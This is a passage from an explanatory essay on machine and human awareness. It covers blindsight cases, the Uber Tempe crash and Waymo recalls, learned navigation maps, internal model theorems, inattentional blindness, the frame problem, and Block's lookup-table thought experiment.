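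They also question what a criterion is. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, without giving anyone a faint experience of one. So perception itself may have a threshold that a signal must pass before there is any experience, whatever the person decides to say. In the example of the faint line, the 4 could be the patient's standard for answering or his brain's threshold for experience. Signal detection theory alone can't distinguish these, because both produce the same answers.

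Michel and Lau concede that a complete absence of awareness is hard to prove, and that some patients are aware of some stimuli. But they argue that a vague sense of something happening can't explain how a patient knows which way a line is tilted. GY's bets make it unlikely that he was simply reluctant to say he saw something, but they don't rule out faint experiences that he could not use to judge his own answers.

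### TN and the red block

New observations of TN have complicated his case. In *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024), de Gelder, Humphrey and Alan Pegna report that he could detect coloured objects, especially red ones, and that he said he was fully aware of their colour. In one test, described by Young, an experimenter put a red and a green Lego block on a table and asked TN to reach for the red one. TN protested that he could not see any blocks. When asked to try again, he looked down, said "it's here", and picked up the red block in one movement.

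He sometimes spent up to a minute turning other objects and holding them at different distances before the colour suddenly "pierced" his eye. He could not pick out green objects, and he found blue difficult. The three researchers firmly believed that he was responding to colour as people ordinarily understand it, and as he had before he went blind.

Humphrey interprets the case differently in his 2025 paper. He says that TN claimed to have no visual sensations anywhere, yet was clearly aware of what he perceived and commented on it without prompting. He now thinks Helen may have been like this too. In his old films she pauses before an obstacle, leans left, then right, and then goes left, as if choosing between routes. Humphrey calls this state "cognitively conscious" without sensation, which is close to Block's super-blindsighter. But a colour that pierces the eye sounds more like a sensation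 than a fact that comes to mind, so TN is a doubtful example.

Other work also suggests that total unawareness is less common than the textbook account implies. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight patients with blindness caused by brain damage. All sometimes reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field, four on more than 10% of trials and four on fewer. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among four levels of clarity instead of answering yes or no, though it does not deny that true blindsight is possible. The dispute remains open, and TN is no longer a simple example of a man avoiding obstacles without any awareness of them.

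### If Phillips is right

If Phillips's account also covers TN's walk, the argument about robots can no longer rely on its second step. A similar problem would affect the experiment that Cruse and Schilling used against insect experience, since it also relied on people saying they had not seen a square they had responded to.

This would not show that robots have experiences. Phillips's claim is about people, whose remaining vision depends on a living brain that had ordinary visual experiences before the damage or still has them on one side. The claim doesn't identify what in that brain produces experience, so nobody could use it to check whether a robot has any. Someone who doubted that the robot with the chair was aware of anything would lose a useful example, but there would still be no positive reason to believe that it was.

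Phillips's point about criteria also applies to what robots report. Suppose a robot's map gives each patch of floor a probability of being occupied. The planner avoids any patch above 30%, but the speech program mentions an object only above 95%. The robot would swerve around a chair leg at 60% but, if asked what was there, would answer that there was nothing. If an engineer lowered the speech threshold to 50%, the robot would mention the chair leg, but the engineer would have no reason to think it had begun to experience its surroundings.

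### Seeing by description

A thought experiment by Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, can make the point about robots with much less reliance on blindsight. In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* (2025), he imagines Alice, who has gone blind but hears very well. Her sunglasses use computer vision to play a quiet, continuous spoken description of whatever is in front of her. She can greet a friend by name, ask about the friend's new hairdo, and remark on the lurid sunset without any visual experience.

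Schubert calls Alice a "sensory mimic". She gets information about sights only as symbols, in this case words, and he argues that such symbols are in principle enough for her to respond successfully to what is there. He doesn't think she lacks the experience just because the processing happens outside her head. In a parallel case, a deaf man named Bob reads descriptions of sounds on his glasses, and Schubert says moving the processors into Bob's skull would not make him hear.

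Alice is a better example for conversation than for navigation. Schubert says in a footnote that Alice would also rely on touch and her sense of her own body to get around, and might need something like proximity beeps to grasp things. Spoken descriptions would be a slow way to guide her around a tripod. But a robot's symbols can include exact coordinates, which its planner can use many times a second, so this slowness limits the example more than the argument.

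Schubert thinks that visual experience requires the symbols to be continually integrated with the detailed pattern they come from. A person looking at a mug has the information that there is a mug, along with a constantly updated three-dimensional model of its surfaces. The model includes a colour and brightness at every visible point, and each point belongs to something they recognise as a mug. They can shift their attention to the handle or a chip in the rim and extract new facts from the same pattern.

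Schubert describes the pattern mathematically as a space of points with values attached to each. For vision, the points make up the visible surfaces, and each has three numbers for colour and one for brightness. For hearing, the points are pitches, and each has only a loudness. This structure helps explain why a colour resembles some colours more than others, and why sights differ from sounds. He accepts that it does not explain why there is any experience of colour at all.

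Shakey would fail this requirement. Its vision programs turned a picture into statements about a box's position and size, and the planner used only those statements. A newer robot could come much closer to meeting it if it kept a coloured three-dimensional model of the room, updated the model from its cameras, and attached the label "chair" to the relevant points while its reasoning program kept examining those points. Engineers could program all of this in advance, so on Schubert's view pre-programmed rules would not in themselves prevent a robot from having experiences.

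An engineer could look for this kind of integration in a robot's program, but nobody can yet look for the transformation π that Klein and Barron require. Alice's case, however, gives Schubert's proposal only limited support. She has the symbols without the pattern and lacks visual experience, which suggests that symbols alone are not enough to produce it. Her case doesn't show that a robot with both would see the chair as a person does, because she also differs from a sighted person in other ways, including the loss of whatever her own visual system used to do.

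## Driverless cars and trained route-finders that meet the unexpected

TN walked past a camera tripod and reported seeing nothing. Conversely, a machine can hit something it has detected, though people who watch the crash often conclude that it was unaware of what was in front of it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the car's recorded data that its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the driving program had tracked her until the car hit her.

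### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving program. It drove itself only on routes that Uber had already mapped, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car had radar, cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The program labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

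The program predicted where an object would go from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the program stopped using the earlier positions. An object labeled "other" also had no goal, so the program treated it as stationary.

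The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking towards that lane from the central reservation on the left. NTSB's timeline shows what the program made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
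| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the program plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it, so the program holds back braking |
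| 0.2 | Bicycle | The program sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

Suppose a car's lidar detects something 6 m to the left of the car's path, and a second later it is 1.4 m closer, which is an ordinary walking pace. If it keeps going, it will reach the path in a little over three seconds, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. Uber's program had collected positions like these, but a change of label alone made it drop every earlier position from its prediction, and it couldn't calculate a speed from the single position that remained. Shakey's planner, by contrast, dealt with the frame problem by deleting only the statements on a short list.

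The car could still have stopped quite late. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. From 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, a car within both limits needs roughly 42 m to stop. By the NTSB's figures, the car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and therefore about 46 m away at 2.5 seconds, when the program predicted that the "bicycle" would continue up the next lane. A correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop, ignoring any delay in the computer and the brakes. By 1.2 seconds, just over 20 m remained.

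Another rule then took effect. When avoiding a collision required more braking than Uber's limits allowed, the program did not brake for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, though the program did not alert her. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the program would brake to its limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

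### Sensors, labels and rules

The car's system reported no faults, and its radar and lidar detected the woman well before she became visible in the forward camera's video, which happened about two seconds before impact. But the program never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's rules assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The driving program could still predict a jaywalker's path from their observed speed, but only if it correctly labelled them as a pedestrian and kept that label.

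This makes it hard to say what kind of surprise the woman was. The program had a category for pedestrians and some response to them, so one could call her an unforeseen instance. But its rules made no allowance for people crossing between crosswalks, which is closer to an unforeseen kind. The event itself was foreseeable, since Tempe had put up four signs on the central reservation telling pedestrians not to cross there, next to a patch of brick paving that looked like a path.

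The program's labels and its rules probably had different origins. Engineers usually train the classifiers in driverless cars on labelled examples, though the NTSB does not describe how Uber built its classifier. The rules for handling a label, such as discarding the tracking history or delaying the brakes, were design decisions. A trained classifier that switches between "vehicle" and "bicycle" might do little harm in a program that keeps a record of where the object has been, and Uber's rule about tracking history would have done little harm if the labels had been steady. Together, the changing labels and the rule left the program without a speed for an object it had been detecting for several seconds.

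Uber later changed the program so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and removed the one-second delay. When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. It reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is Uber's own result, and it doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new software contained other changes too.

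The Volvo's built-in emergency braking, a narrower system, might also have saved her. Uber's system switched it off while driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Brooks would probably have approved of a separate layer that could brake without waiting for a full interpretation of the road.

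Uber's car, then, was aware of the woman in at least one functional sense. It detected her position, and 1.5 seconds before the impact it planned a path around her. In Endsley's terms, it perceived her but neither comprehended what she was nor projected where she was going. The crash shows a serious gap in the car's functional awareness of people crossing roads, but gives little evidence about its awareness of walls or of vehicles that keep to their lanes.

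Engineers have proposed that a vehicle should also keep track of its own limits. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe this as part of a vehicle's "self-awareness", meaning that it represents its capabilities and current performance. They want this information to influence ordinary driving decisions as well as trigger emergency procedures. In Tempe, the program repeatedly relabelled what it was tracking, a sign that it had not reliably identified the object. A monitor that counted these changes could have slowed the car down without classifying the object as a person.

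### Gates, school buses and dark traffic lights

More recent cases come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Waymo's descriptions are therefore public, though brief.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that drove into gates, chains and similar barriers. It lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected or responded to the barriers, without saying which applied in each case. For a program that already avoids solid things in its path, a chain across a driveway is only an unforeseen instance of such a thing. Its thinness could still make it hard to detect, as glass is for a laser scanner.

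Waymo had already identified such barriers as a weakness when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, so the later collisions involved a known problem that it had not finished fixing. It changed the software in stages, and by the end of December 2024 every car had a version that Waymo said made such collisions much less likely.

The cars that passed stopped school buses failed for a different reason. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that some of its cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus, but then drove on too early. Another part of the program, meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and made it move.

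Both rules had existed for some time without this result. The trouble began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how the program predicted what other road users intended to do. School buses are familiar objects, and Waymo had given its cars a response to them, but nobody had foreseen that the new predictor would bring two reasonable rules into conflict. In November, Waymo updated the software so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

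That explanation evidently doesn't cover every case. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, issued a twentieth citation after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations that prompted the examination came after the update. Perhaps some cars failed to recognise that a bus had stopped for children, or more rules conflicted.

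In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, so the rules already covered each dark junction. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car could also send Waymo a request to confirm that its choice was safe. So many cars did this at about the same time that the requests formed a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

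Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a driverless-vehicle safety expert, as saying that these cars generally stop when they are unsure. That is sensible for one car at one junction, and it resembles the self-monitoring that Nolte and colleagues recommend. The surprise came when a whole fleet did it in a blacked-out city. If this counts as an unforeseen kind of situation, the system that lacked a response was Waymo's arrangement of cars and staff rather than any single car. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo responded with an update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively" and promised to improve its emergency procedures.

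A collision in May 2026 bears more directly on what a machine retains about its surroundings. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to by hand. Then something hid the officer from its sensors, and the car was involved in a collision. The Straits Times confirms that outline. AutoSpies (2026), a car news site and a weaker source, adds that cross-traffic blocked the view and that the car rolled forward because the junction looked clear. If so, the car behaved as though the instruction lasted only while the officer was in view. Genghis, the six-legged robot, would stop following a person who stepped behind a cupboard for much the same reason.

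Recognising a danger is also not enough to make a car respond properly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the temporary remedy, which was to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where floods were likely. Waymo's car had an equivalent of the term "wet", which Shakey lacked, but the car's rules did not require it to stop.

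In all these cases, Waymo's staff made the correction, whereas the desert ants that fell into a pit learned to turn away from it by themselves. Waymo can update thousands of cars after one accident, but the update's success depends on how well the engineers describe the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered construction zones on freeways, either because the program failed to recognise the zone or because it gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. All the affected cars had new software by the end of June. In November, after further incidents with closed lanes, Waymo issued another recall and took its cars off freeways.

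### Navigators that learned their own maps

Engineers at Uber and Waymo gave their cars maps of the roads. Researchers have also asked whether a network given no map will form one if it has to navigate.

Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated robots to reach a given point inside buildings. The robots had no camera or rangefinder and could sense only their own movement. A general-purpose neural network with a memory controlled each robot and was rewarded during training for reaching the target. In buildings they had never entered, the robots reached the target about 95% of the time. They followed walls, and could detect a collision when a command to move forward didn't produce the expected movement.

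The researchers then trained a separate network to read a robot's memory, and it could reconstruct a rough plan of the areas the robot had passed through. This alone would show only that the memory contained information about the layout, since such a network can sometimes extract facts that the original system never uses. The researchers got stronger evidence when they gave the memory from a completed trip to a second robot at the same starting point, and it took shortcuts that skipped the first robot's detours. The stored information could therefore guide new action, which makes it a fairly good candidate for a world model.

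The map kept little about parts of the building that the robot had explored and then abandoned. In this respect it was more like the desert ant's home vector, which keeps only what the ant needs to get home, than like Shakey's list of every room. Unlike a home vector, though, it also recorded something about where the robot could and could not go.

A network can also navigate well without an accurate internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. Given a starting point and a destination, the best of them produced valid directions nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, forcing the model to take detours, its accuracy fell to about 67%.

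The researchers also tested whether the models' internal states worked like positions on a map. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow exactly the same onward journeys, while routes that end at different junctions should differ in at least one. The models often failed both tests, even though nearly every turn they proposed was legal. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions included streets that don't exist, some of which could only have been flyovers above real ones.

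A closed street is one of the mildest kinds of unforeseen event, because the other streets haven't changed. A driver with a good map would plan another route, as Shakey did when a box blocked a door. The taxi model seems instead to have learned which turns usually follow others on the way to a destination. Models trained on random routes formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random routes include many turns that a sensible driver would never make.

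Several of the same researchers found a similar gap in a different subject the following year. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' orbits, which it did accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation or any other consistent law. These results show that accurate predictions on familiar cases are weak evidence of an accurate world model. They don't set a limit on what larger systems can learn, because the models were fairly small and built for the experiments.

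### When an internal copy has to arise

Mathematics can say something about when good performance does require a copy of the environment. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024), in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, prove a result about robots that are never surprised, in a precise sense of the word. They treat the robot and its environment as two systems that move from state to state. Each action changes both, and each state of the environment produces a sensor reading. The robot is "surpriseless" if it satisfies this condition for any two sequences of actions, A and B:

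if A and B lead to the same internal state, then A and B lead to the same sensor reading.

Suppose a robot travels round a loop of four rooms, always in the same direction, and only the first room is lit. Its one sensor registers light or dark. Its internal state is a counter that starts at 0 in the first room and goes up by one at each move until it resets. If the counter resets to 0 after 3, the value 0 always goes with light and the other values with dark. If it resets after 1, the value 0 occurs in both the lit first room and the dark third room. In the second case, the robot's state does not always determine what it will sense, so the robot is not surpriseless.

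According to the theorem, a surpriseless robot and its environment are equivalent in the sense mathematicians call bisimulation. One can pair the robot's internal states with the environment's states so that the two starting states form a pair, every action leads from one pair to another, and each internal state determines the reading in any room it is paired with. The proof assumes that the robot and its environment can return to the states they have left. Without this condition, a robot could satisfy the definition by keeping a complete log of its actions and readings, since it would never be in the same internal state twice.

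Bisimulation is weaker than having an exact copy, because the robot only has to mirror the differences that affect what it will sense. If the third room also had a lamp, a counter that alternates between 0 and 1 would be enough, although there are still four rooms. The robot would have the same state in the first room and the third, because nothing it could do would ever make the difference between them show up in its sensor. A counter that runs from 0 to 7 would also work, with two internal states for every room.

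This fits the taxi model, because the theorem covers every possible sequence of actions, including pointless detours, while ordinary taxi rides are a small and orderly selection of them. A model can do almost perfectly on that selection and still have an internal state that doesn't determine which turns are legal after an unusual route. In a related result, *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices.

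Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, look for the smallest internal system that can solve a given task. A robot must be able to update its summary of the past using only that summary, its next action and its next sensor reading. The desert ant's two running totals meet this requirement, but its distance from the nest alone would not, because an ant 50 m from home that walks 10 m north might end up nearer or farther away, depending on which side of the nest it is.

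There is also a philosophical dispute about whether such a match is a representation. Gallistel would say it is if the robot used it to adapt its behaviour. Weinstein and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the structure can emerge in a system that was never meant to form a model. They also cite enactivists, who hold that minds consist in skilled engagement with the world and that a similarity of structure does not make something a representation. The counter in the four rooms mirrors the loop perfectly, but few people would call it aware of the rooms.

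### What people fail to notice

People also miss things in plain view. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in Our Midst*, asked people to watch a video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs, and to count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a black gorilla suit walked among the players for several seconds. About half of the viewers did not notice. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to see something visible because one's attention is elsewhere.

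Experts can also miss the unexpected. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the 24 missed it, though an eye tracker showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it.

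These radiologists were clearly aware of the lungs and the nodules, so failing to respond to something obvious does not prove a general lack of awareness. At most, it shows that they were not aware of the gorilla, and even that conclusion relies on their reports, which Phillips has given reasons to treat carefully. The same caution should apply to machines. If a driverless car crashes into a chain, something went wrong in how it handled the chain, and further tests are needed to show how far the problem extends.

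The human operator in the Tempe crash also failed to notice the pedestrian in time. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her failure does not suggest that she was incapable of seeing pedestrians, because she wasn't looking, whereas the car's sensors were pointed at the pedestrian throughout.

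The comparison with human inattention is limited, because a person needs only a hint to notice what they missed, and the hint can concern almost anything. Most people who missed the gorilla see it at once if they watch the video again and know it is there. They could already recognise a gorilla, but the task they were doing kept them from noticing this one. Uber's program had no comparable way to use a hint. It could keep a record of a jaywalker's path only while the label it had assigned stayed the same. No instruction from the operator could have made it connect the "vehicle" it had tracked at 3.9 seconds with the "bicycle" at 2.6, and engineers had to change the program before it could do so.

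## Two thought experiments about foreseen and unforeseen situations

After the crash in Tempe, Uber's engineers identified and changed rules that had gone wrong. Two thought experiments cast doubt on the hope that enough repairs of this kind would eventually give a machine a suitable response to everything. In a story from Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), designers improve a robot after each failure, and each new version fails in a new way. In Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine has a stored response to everything that could happen to it, and Block argues that it has no intelligence at all.

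### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is locked in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans an action called PULLOUT and gets the wagon out of the room before the explosion. But the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 had stored that fact but had not worked out that the bomb would come out with the battery.

The designers build their next robot, R1D1, to deduce the side effects of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is trying to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels when the bomb explodes. The designers therefore build another robot, R2D1, with a method for labelling each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, when its bomb explodes.

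More knowledge would not have helped R1D1. Dennett imagines a version with the correct probability for every effect it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to pick out that last figure from all the others in time.

R1's mistake does not show that it was unaware of the bomb. R1 had stored the bomb's position and might have steered around the bomb had it been on the floor. But R1 did not use that position when it planned PULLOUT, so its functional awareness of the bomb was limited. People's awareness has similar limits. Dennett points out that people who carefully plan how to move a piano still run into obstacles they could have foreseen.

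### The narrow problem and the broad one

Dennett thinks all three robots suffer from the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower problem. They wanted to describe actions in formal logic and found they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a robot paints a red box blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The box should now be blue and in the garden, but the rules only allow the conclusion that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The programmer has to add what McCarthy and Hayes called frame axioms, which state that moving doesn't change colour and painting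 doesn't change position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms. A robot with 20 actions and 50 properties would need nearly 1,000 axioms to state what its actions don't change.

The obvious remedy is a general assumption that an action leaves everything unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. STRIPS applied this assumption to every statement not on an action's delete list. Ordinary logic can't express it, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. A programmer may later want to add that moving a box into a pot of paint changes its colour, which would have to cancel the conclusion that the colour stays the same. Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. The Encyclopedia's entry, last revised in 2016, describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

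The assumption only works with a suitable vocabulary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with the "fridgeon", which is any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Robot designers also have to choose a suitable vocabulary. Shakey's model gave each box fixed coordinates, so driving across the room changed only the robot's own position. If the model had listed each box's distance from the robot, every movement would have changed almost every entry.

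R1 would have failed even with the narrow problem solved. If the description of PULLOUT mentions the wagon and the battery but not the bomb, R1 would conclude from the assumption that the bomb stays in the room. The designers could add a rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it, but that rule has exceptions, such as a lamp on the wagon that is plugged into the wall.

The broad problem is how a system finds the facts that matter without checking all of them. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to update the position of the cup and of any spoon in it. Which facts matter also depends on the task. When the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf where the cup stood is clear.

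Fast searching isn't enough to solve the problem of deciding what is relevant. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to realise that they are worth searching for. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers such broader worries only superficially related to the original frame problem. That may be right about the logic, but R1's designers would have had to deal with both the original problem and the broader ones.

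### McCarthy, Dreyfus and Wheeler on relevance

McCarthy gave his own example of how much people leave out of consideration. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone asked to solve the puzzle suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. He suggests a helicopter if told there is no bridge, and objects that the boat might leak when he hears the usual solution. Most people assume there is no bridge without thinking about bridges, but they would change their minds at once if somebody mentioned one.

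McCarthy hoped to capture this ability in logic. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved. For the broad one, he liked "prediction problem", a name used by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, and he treated it as unfinished work on expressing facts about the consequences of actions. A robot would also need a program that reasoned from those facts to what it should do, and McCarthy admitted that nobody had one. Existing programs worked only because somebody had debugged their facts, and adding another true statement could make them draw false conclusions.

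McCarthy also distinguished telling a robot something from redesigning it. A person who tells a robot that the bomb will come out with the wagon doesn't need to understand much about how the robot works. McCarthy's approach suggests that R1 would become more aware of its surroundings as its logic let it do more with each fact, even if programmers had written every rule.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that rules applied to stored facts could never capture relevance. Wheeler (2008) sets out Dreyfus's argument in *Cognition in Context*. To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate features such as hair from shadows and highlights. Which features matter depends on a wider context, such as a home, where the program can expect to find people. But it must recognise the home by its relevant features too,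 so it needs a still wider context, and so on without end.

One response is that people also cut their thinking short and make mistakes, so a robot could limit its search. Wheeler replies that a limit helps only if the search still includes roughly the right things, and how to select those is what needed explaining. I think he is right. The regress is less worrying for machines in general, because trained image classifiers can find faces without first recognising a home. But Dreyfus's argument was about explicit rules, and in these classifiers training determines which features matter.

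Dreyfus's alternative draws on Martin Heidegger, who held that people mostly encounter things through what they are doing with them. In Wheeler's example, a driver with a puncture encounters the tyre as the thing that has interrupted her drive, rather than first noticing a lump of rubber of a certain mass and then working out its importance. If Dreyfus is right, R1 could store the position of everything in the room and still be unaware of the danger it was in, because awareness would take a practical skill rather than another fact.

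Wheeler accepts much of this but divides the frame problem in two. He thinks a machine can behave flexibly within a single context through special-purpose links between sensing and acting, as in the robotics that Brooks began. The robot Genghis doesn't have to work out which facts matter for getting a foot over an obstacle, because Brooks connected only a few sensors to its legs. So on Wheeler's view, a robot could be aware of an obstacle without solving the whole frame problem.

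Moving between contexts is harder, since nobody can list all the contexts in advance. Wheeler suggests that it requires a system whose many parts continuously influence one another, but he offers this only as the beginnings of a possible solution. R1 needed something like such a system, because the wagon was a way to save the battery but had also become a threat. Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots "respond only to fixed isolable features of the environment". This objection applies to Genghis, and it is consistent with Wheeler's claim that such robots solve only the part of the problem that arises within a context.

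### Trained systems

A trained network contains no list of frame axioms, so the narrow problem doesn't arise for it in its original form. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested the broad problem on 13 versions of language models. Oka asked each model to act as a city guide and gave it ten facts, including a broken-down car, a building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa in flower. The model had to decide which facts affected the route to the library, then allow for a closed path and an extra trip to a museum. Oka ran the prompt five times per model and scored each answer out of 60. Several commercial models scored consistently high, while the open models' scores varied.

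This is encouraging, but R1 faced a harder task. Oka's prompt listed ten facts and asked which ones mattered. Nobody asked R1 whether it mattered that the bomb was on the wagon, so it would have had to pick out that fact from everything it had stored.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models still face a "prediction frame problem" because they are limited to their training data and cannot keep learning as language changes. That seems too strong for facts in a prompt, since the better models in Oka's test could plan around a path that had just closed. The argument is more convincing for patterns learned in training, such as those of the taxi-route model, which did much worse after researchers closed a few streets.

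A trained network is unlikely to get stuck like R2D1, because it doesn't go through its knowledge one item at a time. But it can still repeat R1's mistake when a fact that rarely mattered in training turns out to be important.

### A table with an entry for everything

Block's machine doesn't need to search for relevant facts. The original version holds an hour-long typed conversation. People can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense, perhaps as imitations of Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine finds a listed conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next line, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

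He was attacking the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever comes up. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, and he argued that this depends partly on how a system produces its responses. He extended the argument to robots. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures, and only a finite number of such series are possible in a given time, so a team could list those too, with a suitable movement for each.

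A robot with a single forward-facing rangefinder makes the sizes easier to see. Suppose each reading is a whole number from 0 to 255, for the distance in centimetres to whatever is ahead. After each reading, the robot looks up the entire series so far and carries out the command stored with it. If it drives forward 50 cm at each step, three of the entries might be:

| Readings so far | What would produce them | Stored command |
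|---|---|---|
| 250, 200, 150 | A chair standing still | Turn left |
| 250, 250, 250 | A person walking ahead at the robot's speed | Keep going |
| 250, 150, 50 | A person walking towards the robot | Stop |

The middle column is only for the reader, and the robot stores nothing like it. The robot never subtracts one reading from another, because the programmers did the subtraction when they chose the commands. Someone watching might still think that the robot could tell how fast things were moving, which Uber's program failed to do in Tempe.

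With 256 possible readings at each step, the number of different series after ten steps is

256¹⁰ = (2⁸)¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Including the shorter series adds about 0.4% to the table's size. If each command took up one byte, the table would fill more than a trillion one-terabyte drives. At ten readings a second, it would cover one second of driving, and each additional reading would multiply its size by 256.

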